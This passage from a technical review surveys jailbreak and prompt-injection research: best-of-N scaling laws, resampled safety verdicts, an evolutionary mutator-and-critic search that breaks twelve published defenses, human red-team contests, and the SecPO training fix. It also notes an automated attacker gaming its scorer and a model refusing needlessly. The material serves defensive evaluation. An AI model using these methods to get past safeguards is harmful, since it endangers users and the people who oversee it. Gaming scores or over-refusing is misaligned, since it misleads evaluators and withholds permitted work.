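where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which here is just a constant. This is a power law with the same $b$. Schaeffer's group also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this form.

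Their explanation accounts for the one clear exception in the original study, Llama 3 8B, where the success rate rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request on that model within its budget, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the rise.

### The dispute over the law

Three studies from 2026 disagree about what happens at very large $N$. The first, by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, keeps the power law and offers a better way to fit it. They assume that $p$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, estimate these from $n$ tries per request, and extrapolate:

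$$1 - \mathrm{ASR}@N \approx (1 - \mathrm{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 40% of requests are still unbroken after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.5, about 13% should remain after 1,000.

They compared this with a more obvious method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true $p$. That method gives any request with no successes a $p$ of zero, and so predicts that it will never succeed. But a request with a true $p$ of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries, and less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

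Feng's group tested three attacks on two models with two automatic judges. From 100 tries per request, the Beta method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. For example, when they attacked GPT-4.1 mini with random text changes, the obvious method predicted 77%, the Beta method predicted 89%, and the actual rate was 93%.

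Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a different law when the attacker also adds an adversarial suffix, such as one from GCG. Without a suffix, the share of unbroken requests fell as a power of $N$. With a strong suffix on a weak model, it fell much faster, roughly as

$$1 - \mathrm{ASR}@N \approx C N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N}.$$

The number $\mu$ depends on how safe the safest request is. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If the suffix gives even the safest request a 1% chance of a harmful answer, $\mu$ is about 0.01, and the exponential dominates after a few hundred tries. Halder's group saw this shift to an exponential on Llama-3.2-3B, but a stronger OpenAI model still followed a power law with the suffix.

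Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the usual reading of the exponential. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of $p$, rather than $p$ itself, follows a roughly bell-shaped curve across requests. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than a power law needs, and the exponent rises slowly with the number of tries. For very large $N$, it is approximately

$$b(N) \approx \frac{\log N - m}{s^2},$$

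where $m$ is the average of $-\log p$ and $s$ is its spread.

Biroli tested this with 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 variants of each. On one small Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling at a constant. Biroli also fitted the competing statistical models on at most 100 variants and used them to predict the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000. Predictions from Biroli's own model were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and those from Feng's Beta model by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on another.

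Biroli argues that any finite test will produce an exponential. A test with 400 requests averages 400 exponentials. Once the attack has broken all but the hardest request, only one exponential is left, and the curve drops quickly whatever the true law is. Biroli checked this by drawing smaller sets of requests at random. The drop came at a larger $N$ when the set had more requests, as expected if the size of the test causes the drop.

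This is convincing for attacks without a suffix. Halder's group could still be right about attacks with one, because a strong suffix could raise the chance of success on every request, including those outside the test. An experiment that used a suffix and tested many more requests could show whether the suffix or the size of the test is responsible for the exponential. It would be the suffix if the exponential always began at about the same $N$, and the size of the test if the exponential began at a larger $N$ as requests were added.

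Biroli's evidence also has limits. The language models tested had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do, though the structure of Biroli's statistical model also held for random changes to the text. The main judge was very unreliable. In a human audit, only 14% of the replies it had flagged on one model were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The predictions worked about equally well with either judge, but the absolute success rates depend heavily on which judge is used.

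The form of the curve may also depend on how researchers measure effort. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) measured effort in computation instead of tries, across four kinds of attack, and fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off.

When a developer extrapolates from 100 tries to 1,000, the choice of law makes little difference as long as the law allows for variation between requests. The choice matters much more for distant forecasts. The estimate of 3 million tries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumes a constant exponent. If the exponent rises, as Biroli expects, an attacker would need fewer tries.

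### Single tries and repeated tries

Many safety tests measure how often a defense stops a single attempt. An attacker who can try again needs only one success, so a defense can score well on these tests and still offer little protection.

The best attack can also depend on the number of tries. Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. On GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM did better with one try per request, but random changes had overtaken it by the 15th try. At 1,000 tries, random changes succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

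Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found a similar reversal between two defenses, SAGE and Llama Guard 3. SAGE tells the model to check whether a request is harmful before answering it, while Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier that screens the request. The researchers rewrote each of 100 harmful requests in an unusual format and sent each rewritten prompt 100 times to Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google.

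| Defense | Single tries stopped | Requests lost in 100 tries | Expected loss if all requests were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 12 | 18 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.6% | 10 | 99 |

SAGE let through about a twentieth as many tries as the classifier, but slightly more requests had at least one try get through. Its few failures were spread over many requests, while the classifier failed repeatedly on the same ones. The last column, calculated from the single-try rates, shows how misleading those rates can be without information about individual requests.

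Another defense, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases a request several times and takes a vote on the replies. On two of the models, it reduced the success rate of single tries from about 50% to 33%. Over 100 tries, it prevented success on only two requests in 100 on one model and four on the other. The researchers had accidentally given this defense an advantage by showing its internal judge the original request, so it would probably do worse in practice.

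Best-of-N also fails against some defenses. With the kind of surface changes that Hughes's group used, 100 tries almost never got past SAGE. The rewritten format succeeded much more often, but only with repeated tries. The results below are all against SAGE, and the last column counts only answers with specific, usable details.

| Model | Surface changes, 100 tries | New format, one try | New format, 100 tries | Usable answers, 100 tries |
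|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 4.7% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 1.8% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 0.2% | 15% | 1% |

(The 15% for Gemma and the earlier loss of 12 requests come from separate runs with slightly different versions of the format.)

The last column shows that about a third of the apparent successes on Llama and Qwen gave the attacker something usable, and on Gemma only one request did. Under the usual rules, a reply can count as harmful even if it only describes the topic in general terms or barely addresses the request. The researchers regard these figures as minimums because they graded only replies that the judge had already marked as successes. Hughes's group accepted partial information, so its counts may also include many answers of limited use, although the group described most of its successes as comprehensive.

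### Why a verdict can be resampled

SAGE is vulnerable because the model produces its safety verdict and its answer in a single reply. The model chooses each token of the verdict partly at random, so every new try also gives the attacker a new verdict.

Suppose the model wrongly decides that a harmful request is acceptable 1% of the time, and then gives a harmful answer half the time. Each try succeeds with a probability of 0.5%, and 100 tries succeed with a probability of

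$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 39\%.$$

Now suppose the verdict is wrong on the same share of requests but never changes for a given prompt. At most 1% of requests can then succeed, however often the attacker resamples the answer. The two defenses would look the same in a test with one try per request.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by setting the attacked model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from both the verdict and the answer. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which gets its verdict from a separate model that always runs at temperature zero. The table shows how many of 100 requests were lost at the normal temperature and then at zero.

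| Model | No defense | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

On the three smaller models, removing the randomness eliminated most or all of SAGE's losses, a much larger drop than without a defense. SelfDefend's losses fell much less. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model were in the same direction, but the difference between the two defenses was within the margin of error.

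A defense that gives a fixed verdict isn't necessarily better. At the normal temperature, SelfDefend lost more requests than SAGE on both Qwen and Gemma, although repeating the same prompt couldn't exploit its errors.

An attacker can also get a new verdict from a fixed classifier by changing the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, 13 requests got past Llama Guard 3 when the rewritten prompt stayed the same between tries, and 57 did when its wording varied. For SAGE, the counts were 67 and 74, so varying the wording made no clear difference. The group proposes that success against a classifier depends on how many genuinely different prompts it has to judge, because each one is another chance to make a mistake.

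Standardizing the text first, which a developer might try as a defense, did not make the variants identical. After the researchers converted unusual characters to standard ones, made everything lowercase and removed extra spaces, all 100 variants of a request still differed from one another.

They recommend separating the safety check from the answer and making its verdict deterministic. Combining SAGE with a classifier might also help, since each stopped some attacks that the other missed. But nobody has tested the combination against a varied version of the new format, which broke both defenses. They also didn't measure how often the combination would refuse harmless requests.

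The same study includes a useful warning for evaluators. In the first version of the experiment, the prompt was fixed and the attacked model's temperature was zero, so the 100 tries were really one try repeated 100 times. Nothing in the individual replies revealed the mistake. The researchers now recommend counting how many different replies each request produces. (Identical refusals from a classifier are normal, so a low count is only a reason to check.)

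### Repeated attempts on newer models

All the best-of-N results above are for models released by 2025. For the leading models of 2026, most published figures on repeated attempts are for prompt injection, using carefully designed attacks rather than random ones. These figures are therefore weak evidence about best-of-N itself, but they also show that attackers are more likely to succeed with many attempts than with one.

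According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a test by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every target had been equally vulnerable, a 4.7% chance per attempt would have given success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The much lower measured rate of 63% after 100 attempts suggests that some targets were far harder than others, as in the jailbreak studies. The three measured rates roughly fit a power law with a $b$ of about 0.4.

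The results also depend on the model's task. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 200 attempts when the model was writing code. When it was operating a computer through a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Additional safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 in another Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 used a web browser. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark.

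These improvements are probably real, but good scores may partly reflect easy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and describes training a model to find stronger attacks. Dziemian (2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

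Most developers publish too little data for their models to be compared in this way. VentureBeat compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic published success rates for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score.

Even thousands of failed attempts leave some uncertainty. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to manipulate an assistant running Opus 4.6 failed. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, this would rule out a success rate above about 0.05% per attempt with 95% confidence. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed.

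## Twelve language-model defenses retested in 2025

An attacker can have a language model read failed attempts and write better ones, which blind sampling doesn't do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues ran this kind of search against eight published defenses. They attacked four others with reinforcement learning, which also retrains the attacking model on its results. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

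### Four kinds of defense

Two of the 12 defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the rest are meant to stop prompt injection. They work in four ways:

- Prompting defenses change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective instruction that its designers optimized with gradients.
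- Training defenses change the model itself. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign teach it to ignore instructions in a part of the input reserved for untrusted data. Circuit Breakers, which Hughes's group had also attacked, disrupts harmful text as the model begins to write it.
- Filters are separate models that screen text and block whatever they classify as an attack. The four tested were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
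- Secret-knowledge defenses run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request. If the agent still takes the same actions, the text it read probably caused them.

### Fixed attacks and new attacks

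Nasr's group ran the search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated assistant handles jobs such as sending messages and booking travel. An attack succeeded if the assistant carried out the planted task. The search had up to 800 queries per case. The fixed attack was a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a trained version of Llama-3.3-70B. The median includes only successful attacks. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the assistant completed.

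| Defense | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

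Meta-SecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of only 2%, which the new attack raised to 96%. PIGuard and MELON had also appeared perfect, but the new attack beat them most of the time. Several of the other defenses had never looked strong on Gemini, where the fixed attack worked nearly as often with Spotlighting or Model Armor as with no defense. The paper's text gives a rate "as low as 1%" for the fixed attack on the two prompting defenses against injection, but that figure comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, and Meta-SecAlign provided most of the protection.

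Reinforcement learning did at least as well against the other four defenses. It succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers and 98% of the time against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as for an undefended model.

The attacker's knowledge also affected the results. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge. In the filter tests, the attacker received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see.

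Two of the filters, Protect AI and PIGuard, also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. PromptGuard blocked few attacks and few ordinary tasks.

The study left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen cases, planted text can't add an action to such a plan, so the search would certainly have failed. According to Nasr's group, these defenses suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. Still, because the study excluded them, it doesn't show that search can defeat every kind of defense.

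### Are prompting defenses worthless?

Nasr's group concluded that Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching make a model no more robust than having no defense. Their results support this for Gemini and Llama, but it is doubtful for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting, a difference of about 22 cases out of 80. The researchers ran the search only once per case, and its results vary a lot between runs, so the true effect could be smaller. They expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too but didn't test this.

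Other studies have also found partial protection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several of the same defenses on a small Qwen model. There, Prompt Sandwiching cut the success of a genetic search from 57.5% to 27.5%. (The percentages all move in steps of 2.5 points, so each one probably comes from 40 cases.)

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model gets up to 15 rounds against a defending one. In six of the scenarios, they added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later text that contradicts it. With the paragraph, attacks succeeded in 70 of 270 runs, down from 110. The effect varied widely between scenarios. Forged reviewer scores fooled the defenders in 13 of 45 runs without the paragraph and in none with it.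 In another scenario, the defenders gave away a secret in 18 of 45 runs both with and without the paragraph.

A good prompt can therefore make some attacks harder, at least for an attacker with a limited budget, but these results give no evidence that it can stop a persistent attacker.

### A pool, a writer and a critic

The search used by Nasr's group follows the usual evolutionary pattern, but language models do two of the jobs:

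1. Keep a pool of past attempts, each with a score and a record of how the target responded.
2. Show some of these attempts, both strong ones and random ones, to a language model called the mutator, and ask it for eight new ones.
3. Plant each new attempt in the material that the target reads, and run the target.
4. Have a second model, the critic, comment on what the target did and score it from 1 to 10 for progress toward the attacker's goal.
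5. Add the results to the pool and return to step 2, until an attempt succeeds or the queries run out.

The method uses a critic because most attempts fail, and a record of only failures gives the mutator nothing to build on. Uesato's group had the same problem with the humanoid that almost never fell. Nasr's group notes that with only a yes-or-no score, the method would essentially become a random search.

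The pool also has to stay varied, or it would soon fill up with near copies of the current best attempt. The group used a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts attempts into a grid by their length and the variety of their words. Each cell $c$ keeps only its highest-scoring attempt:

$$e_c = \arg\max_{x \in c} s(x),$$

where $s(x)$ is the critic's score. A long attempt that scores 4 can then survive alongside short ones that score 8, as long as no other attempt in its own cell does better, and the mutator can return to it later. The search also divides its candidates among several separate pools, called islands. In a later reimplementation by Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, the grid had ten levels of length and ten of variety, and each of five islands passed its best attempt to the next one every ten generations.

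### How much the evolution adds

Nasr's group doubts that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much. They compared the version with islands and a grid to a simple one with a single pool, and the elaborate version was better in only a few settings. They used the elaborate version for the remaining experiments without tuning it.

The mutator was more sophisticated than one that changes tokens or pixels at random, which uses no knowledge of the target. It was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning budget set to the maximum, and it was given the attacker's goal and the actions the target had to take.

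The query counts also suggest that in the easy cases the attacks succeeded mainly because of the mutator. With eight attempts per round, a median of 13 or 14 queries means that half of the successful attacks needed no more than two rounds, which is too few for evolution to have contributed much. It could have contributed more on harder targets, such as Meta-SecAlign, where the median of 37 queries falls in the fifth round, or MELON with GPT-5 Mini, where the median of 110 falls in the fourteenth.

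Jain and colleagues tested directly whether learning from failures helps. Their main experiment can't settle this by itself. Using three leading models as both attackers and defenders, they found success rates of 0% to 1% after one round and 7.9% to 16.8% after 15. This looks like strong evidence of learning, but if each round had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 rounds would succeed with a probability of

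$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%.$$

Repetition alone could therefore explain most of the increase. The researchers also ran a control experiment on three scenarios, giving some attackers a record of their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and others no such record. Both had 15 tries. Attackers with the record succeeded in 13 of 36 runs and attackers without it in none. Blind sampling from a capable model was useless here, and feedback made the difference. (The scenarios were a small selection, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.)

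The method's loop is simple, but it depends on a strong model to write the attempts and, against harder targets, on feedback. Although this method and Square Attack are both called "search", they are quite different.

### What the defenses had faced before

Most of these defenses had never faced a strong gradient attack before the retest, so it is not another case of search breaking defenses that had withstood such attacks. Their designers had usually tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose optimizers that had small budgets and were not adapted to the defense.

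In its replay experiment, Jain's group saved input sequences that had beaten one model and sent them again to that model and to two others. The sequences worked in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on the others. A fixed list of attacks is therefore a weak test, since a model can resist most of them merely because they were written for a different model.

Nasr's group used a gradient attack on only one of the 12 defenses, RPO. The attack, an ordinary version of GCG, succeeded 96% of the time, nearly the same as the 98% for reinforcement learning. Gradient attacks in *Claudini* had also beaten Meta-SecAlign, although on the much easier task of making it print a fixed word.

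Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using mainly gradient-based attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they tested eight defenses, including filters, Prompt Sandwiching, paraphrasing and adversarial training. They had full access to the agents, which used small open models, and adapted GCG or a related method to each defense. The attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense. On the agent with a Llama 3 model, plain injected instructions had succeeded only 9% of the time without any defense.

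Adapting the suffixes to the paraphrasing defense raised their success rate against the Llama agent from 8% to 54%. Zhan and colleagues also tried an evolutionary attack, but it performed poorly, possibly because the prompts were much longer than in ordinary jailbreaks. They replaced it with a gradient-based method, which worked well.

Together, the two studies are good evidence that these kinds of defenses fail against attackers who adapt to them, but they do little to show that search works better than gradients.

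### Search against trained attackers

Nasr's group didn't run search and reinforcement learning on the same defense either, and later comparisons conflict on which is stronger. *PISmith* (2026), which introduces an attack trained by reinforcement learning, tested three search methods on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. These succeeded on average 11%, 16% and 21% of the time, while an older attack trained by reinforcement learning reached 48% with one attempt and 70% with ten. But in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, genetic search beat both the PISmith attack and the older one on the small Qwen model, with and without defenses.

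The results differ partly because the studies define success differently. In *PISmith*, TAP, which explores branching revisions of an attack, had the lowest success rate of the three search methods, at 11%. Chen and colleagues also ran TAP on an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model and got 85%. They counted a case as broken if any of up to 800 attempts worked, while *PISmith* scored a single attempt. The two studies also used different tasks, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap.

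### Human attackers

Nasr's group also held a competition with more than 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for AgentDojo scenarios and watched how the target responded.

The search and the competition had 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense in common. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

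This comparison favors the humans because it pits a crowd against a single run of the search. If 100 people each had a 5% chance on some scenario, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Several independent runs would probably have narrowed the gap with the crowd, since the search's results vary so much.

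The search was therefore about as good as a dedicated individual. It still missed nearly a third of the scenarios, and at least one person broke each of them, so an evaluator who used only the search would have wrongly counted those as safe.

### An attacker that gamed its scorer

An automated attacker maximizes a score, so it can reward-hack like any other optimizer. This happened in tests of StruQ, where the attacker had to make the model print a particular phrase and was scored only on how likely the model was to produce it. In one setup, the attacker could choose the phrase as well as the text around it, and it learned to repeat a string many times. This raised the score because language models tend to continue repetitions, but it didn't show whether StruQ could keep a model on its task.

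Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. The competition also needed human judges because AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes gave the wrong result and participants appealed.

The benchmark from Chen's group counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the reply. When the researchers read 1,024 replies, they found 67 false successes, many of them because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is part of "indicate". They switched to having three language models judge each reply three times and requiring all nine judgments to agree. This method made no mistakes on the same replies.

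### A reply from Meta-SecAlign's designers

*SecPO* is the most substantial reply from designers of a broken defense. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner had worked on both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. They concede that new adaptive attacks succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time, and they blame two features of its training. (Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search experiments for Nasr's group, is also one of the paper's authors.)

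Meta-SecAlign's first problem was that it had trained only on weak, fixed attacks. For each training example, the new method makes 240 attempts to find a strong injection against the current model, then trains the model on the best one. This is adversarial training, much as Mądry's group had described it for images.

The second problem was the training objective. For each injected input $x_{\text{inj}}$, the training data include a good answer, which does the user's task, and a bad answer, which follows the injection. Meta-SecAlign's objective rewards the model for preferring the good answer more strongly than the original, undefended model did on the same input. This is a low standard because the undefended model often prefers the bad answer on injected inputs. SecPO instead compares the model with the undefended model's behavior on the clean input $x_{\text{clean}}$, which is the same input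 without the injection.

Let $\Delta_\theta(x)$ be the log-probability that the model in training gives the good answer to input $x$, minus the log-probability that it gives the bad one, and let $\Delta_0(x)$ be the same difference for the undefended model. SecPO then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(x_{\text{inj}}) - \Delta_0(x_{\text{clean}})]\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Meta-SecAlign's objective is the same except that it uses $\Delta_0(x_{\text{inj}})$ instead of $\Delta_0(x_{\text{clean}})$.

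Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model in training has no preference between the two answers. The undefended model favors the bad answer by 20 units of log-probability on the injected input, and the good answer by 30 on the clean one. (These preferences are invented.) The old objective puts the model in training ahead of its reference by $0.1 \times 20 = 2$, so the next training step's strength is proportional to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. The new objective puts it behind by $0.1 \times 30 = 3$, so the strength is proportional to $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$. The new objective therefore makes the training step about eight times as strong on an example that the model still handles badly.

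Chen's group tested the result on Qwen3.6-27B, using the search from Nasr's group with up to 800 attempts on each of the 80 AgentDojo cases. The search succeeded on 81.3% of the cases with no defense, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign's original training and 8.8%, or seven cases, with the new training. The original training thus reduced the number of successful attacks by only two. The average cost of a successful attack also rose from \$5.92 to \$34.90.

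On a separate test of instruction following, stronger training attacks alone lowered the genetic search's success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new objective lowered it to 13.3%. Training used a different search method from those in the tests, so the model had not simply learned to resist the test attack. The defended model did about as well as the undefended one on ordinary tasks.

This is strong evidence that some of the failures in 2025 came from poor training rather than from a limit on what training can do. It is weaker evidence about attackers with full access. The paper reports better resistance to GCG, but it concentrates on attackers who can't see the model's weights, even though the weights are public.

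Chen and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved. Most of the attacks that still work resemble social engineering, and the researchers expect stronger ones to follow. They also warn that a model can look secure by refusing too much. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the ordinary tasks in one agent benchmark, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. The researchers attribute much of Opus's lower score to unnecessary refusals.

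## Why simple search competes with gradients, and where it loses

The seven cases differ in what the search knew, what it competed with and how clearly it won.

| Case | Feedback used | Human design built in | Budget | Rival method | Winner | Why the target failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image defenses of 2018 | Class scores | Size of the trial changes | Up to about 800,000 queries per image | Gradient attacks | Search at first, about even once the gradients were repaired | Errors remained nearby behind useless gradients |
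| Square Attack | Class scores | Stripes and shrinking squares | 5,000 to 20,000 queries per run | Gradient attacks | Search on MNIST, gradients on nearly all CIFAR-10 models | Small changes still caused errors, some hidden by masking |
| Agents in mazes and simulators | Average reward, or a predicted chance of failure | Rules for altering mazes, records of old failures | With the predictor, a median of 5 to 33 episodes per failure | Random testing | Guided search | Some situations were rare in training |
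| Reward hacking | The score being maximized | The scoring rule | Five hours of training for the Q\*bert bug | Other search methods, if any | No clear winner | The score did not measure the intended task |
| Suffixes against refusal training | Probability of the reply's first word | Handwritten template, reused suffixes | Up to 10,000 queries per run | GCG | Search with a template, gradients level or ahead without one | Refusals did not carry over to unfamiliar prompts |
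| Best-of-N jailbreaking | Success or failure | Choice of readable changes | Up to 10,000 tries per request | Repeating the plain request | Random changes | Refusals are partly random, and the attacker can retry |
| Twelve defenses of 2025 | A critic's score and the target's responses | A language model that writes the attempts | Up to 800 queries per case | Fixed lists of old attacks | Search | Designers had trained and tested against weak attacks |

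Search and gradient attacks can be compared on the same targets only for the image defenses, Square Attack and the suffixes. In all three cases, gradient attacks matched or beat search on most targets once researchers had repaired the gradient attacks or given both methods the same help. That search sometimes wins is therefore less puzzling than that it comes close at all with only a single score from each query.

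Simple search's ability to compete with gradients has four plausible explanations: few of an input's dimensions matter, inputs that cause errors lie close to ordinary ones, gradients are a poor guide to changing text, and researchers mostly publish successes.

### How many dimensions matter

In theory, search should do very poorly on images because they have so many dimensions, or numbers that the attacker can change independently. Each pixel has three color values, so a 224-by-224 color image has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ dimensions.

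Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied how much an optimizer loses by seeing only a function's values and not its gradient. They considered convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false bottoms. After $k$ steps in $d$ dimensions, the remaining errors are at most about

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{k}} \;\text{ with gradients} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{C\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{k}} \;\text{ without},$$

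where $C$ depends on the problem. To reach the same error, the method without gradients therefore needs about $d$ times as many steps. Duchi's group also proved that no method limited to function values can do much better on every such problem. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, likewise found that methods of this kind usually need at most $d$ times as many iterations as gradient methods.

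The factor of $d$ arises because a random direction in high dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If $u$ is a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions and $g$ is the gradient, the average of $(u \cdot g)^2$ is $\|g\|^2/d$.

By this rule, ten gradient steps on an ImageNet picture would correspond to about 1.5 million queries, but Square Attack needed 73 on average to fool ResNet-50. This result is consistent with the theory because the theory covers the hardest problems of a given size and measures how long it takes to get close to the lowest point, while an attacker can stop as soon as the classifier makes an error.

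Square Attack also searches far fewer dimensions than the image has. Suppose every pixel in a color channel has the same slope within each block of 50 × 50 pixels. About 20 blocks cover the image, so with three channels there are about 60 different slopes. For an attacker who changes whole blocks together, the problem's effective dimension is then about 60 instead of 150,528.

Moving whole squares misses fine patterns. If the slopes alternate in sign like the colors on a checkerboard, a square with an even side covers as many positive slopes as negative ones, so moving it as a unit has no effect. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore proved convergence only for a version in which each pixel gets its own random sign. The finished attack is twice as fast but relies on the slopes of real classifiers not alternating this way.

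Structured changes are only part of the explanation. Andriushchenko's group also tested a version without stripes or squares, which started from random noise and changed scattered pixels, and it still needed only 393 queries on average.

### Language models with billions of parameters

Theory and practice differ even more when researchers use search to train language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) applied SPSA, which Uesato's group had used against image defenses, to a model's parameters instead of an image's pixels. On a model with 13 billion parameters, the best version of their method came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It took 20,000 steps, which is 32 times the 625 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, whereas theory would suggest 13 billion times as many.

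Their explanation uses the curvature of the loss. A random step is mostly sideways, but moving sideways does harm only where the loss curves upward. If $H$ is the matrix of curvatures, its effective rank is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{\|H\|},$$

the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. If ten directions are equally curved and the other billions are flat, $r$ is 10. Malladi's group proved that under certain assumptions the slowdown depends on $r$ and not on the number of parameters.

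They didn't measure $r$ for a large model because it would have taken too much computation. Instead, they cited earlier work in which fine-tuning succeeded with fewer than 200 adjustable parameters. Their method worked only with a suitable prompt, which made the new task resemble what the model had already learned. A low effective dimension may therefore be typical of well-trained models on familiar tasks rather than of large networks in general.

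In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models without gradients. At each step, they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scored them, and added a weighted average of the 30 changes to the original. Changes whose copies scored above the group's average got positive weights, and the rest got negative ones. For much of the training, all 30 copies were worse than the original, but the weighted average of their changes still improved it.

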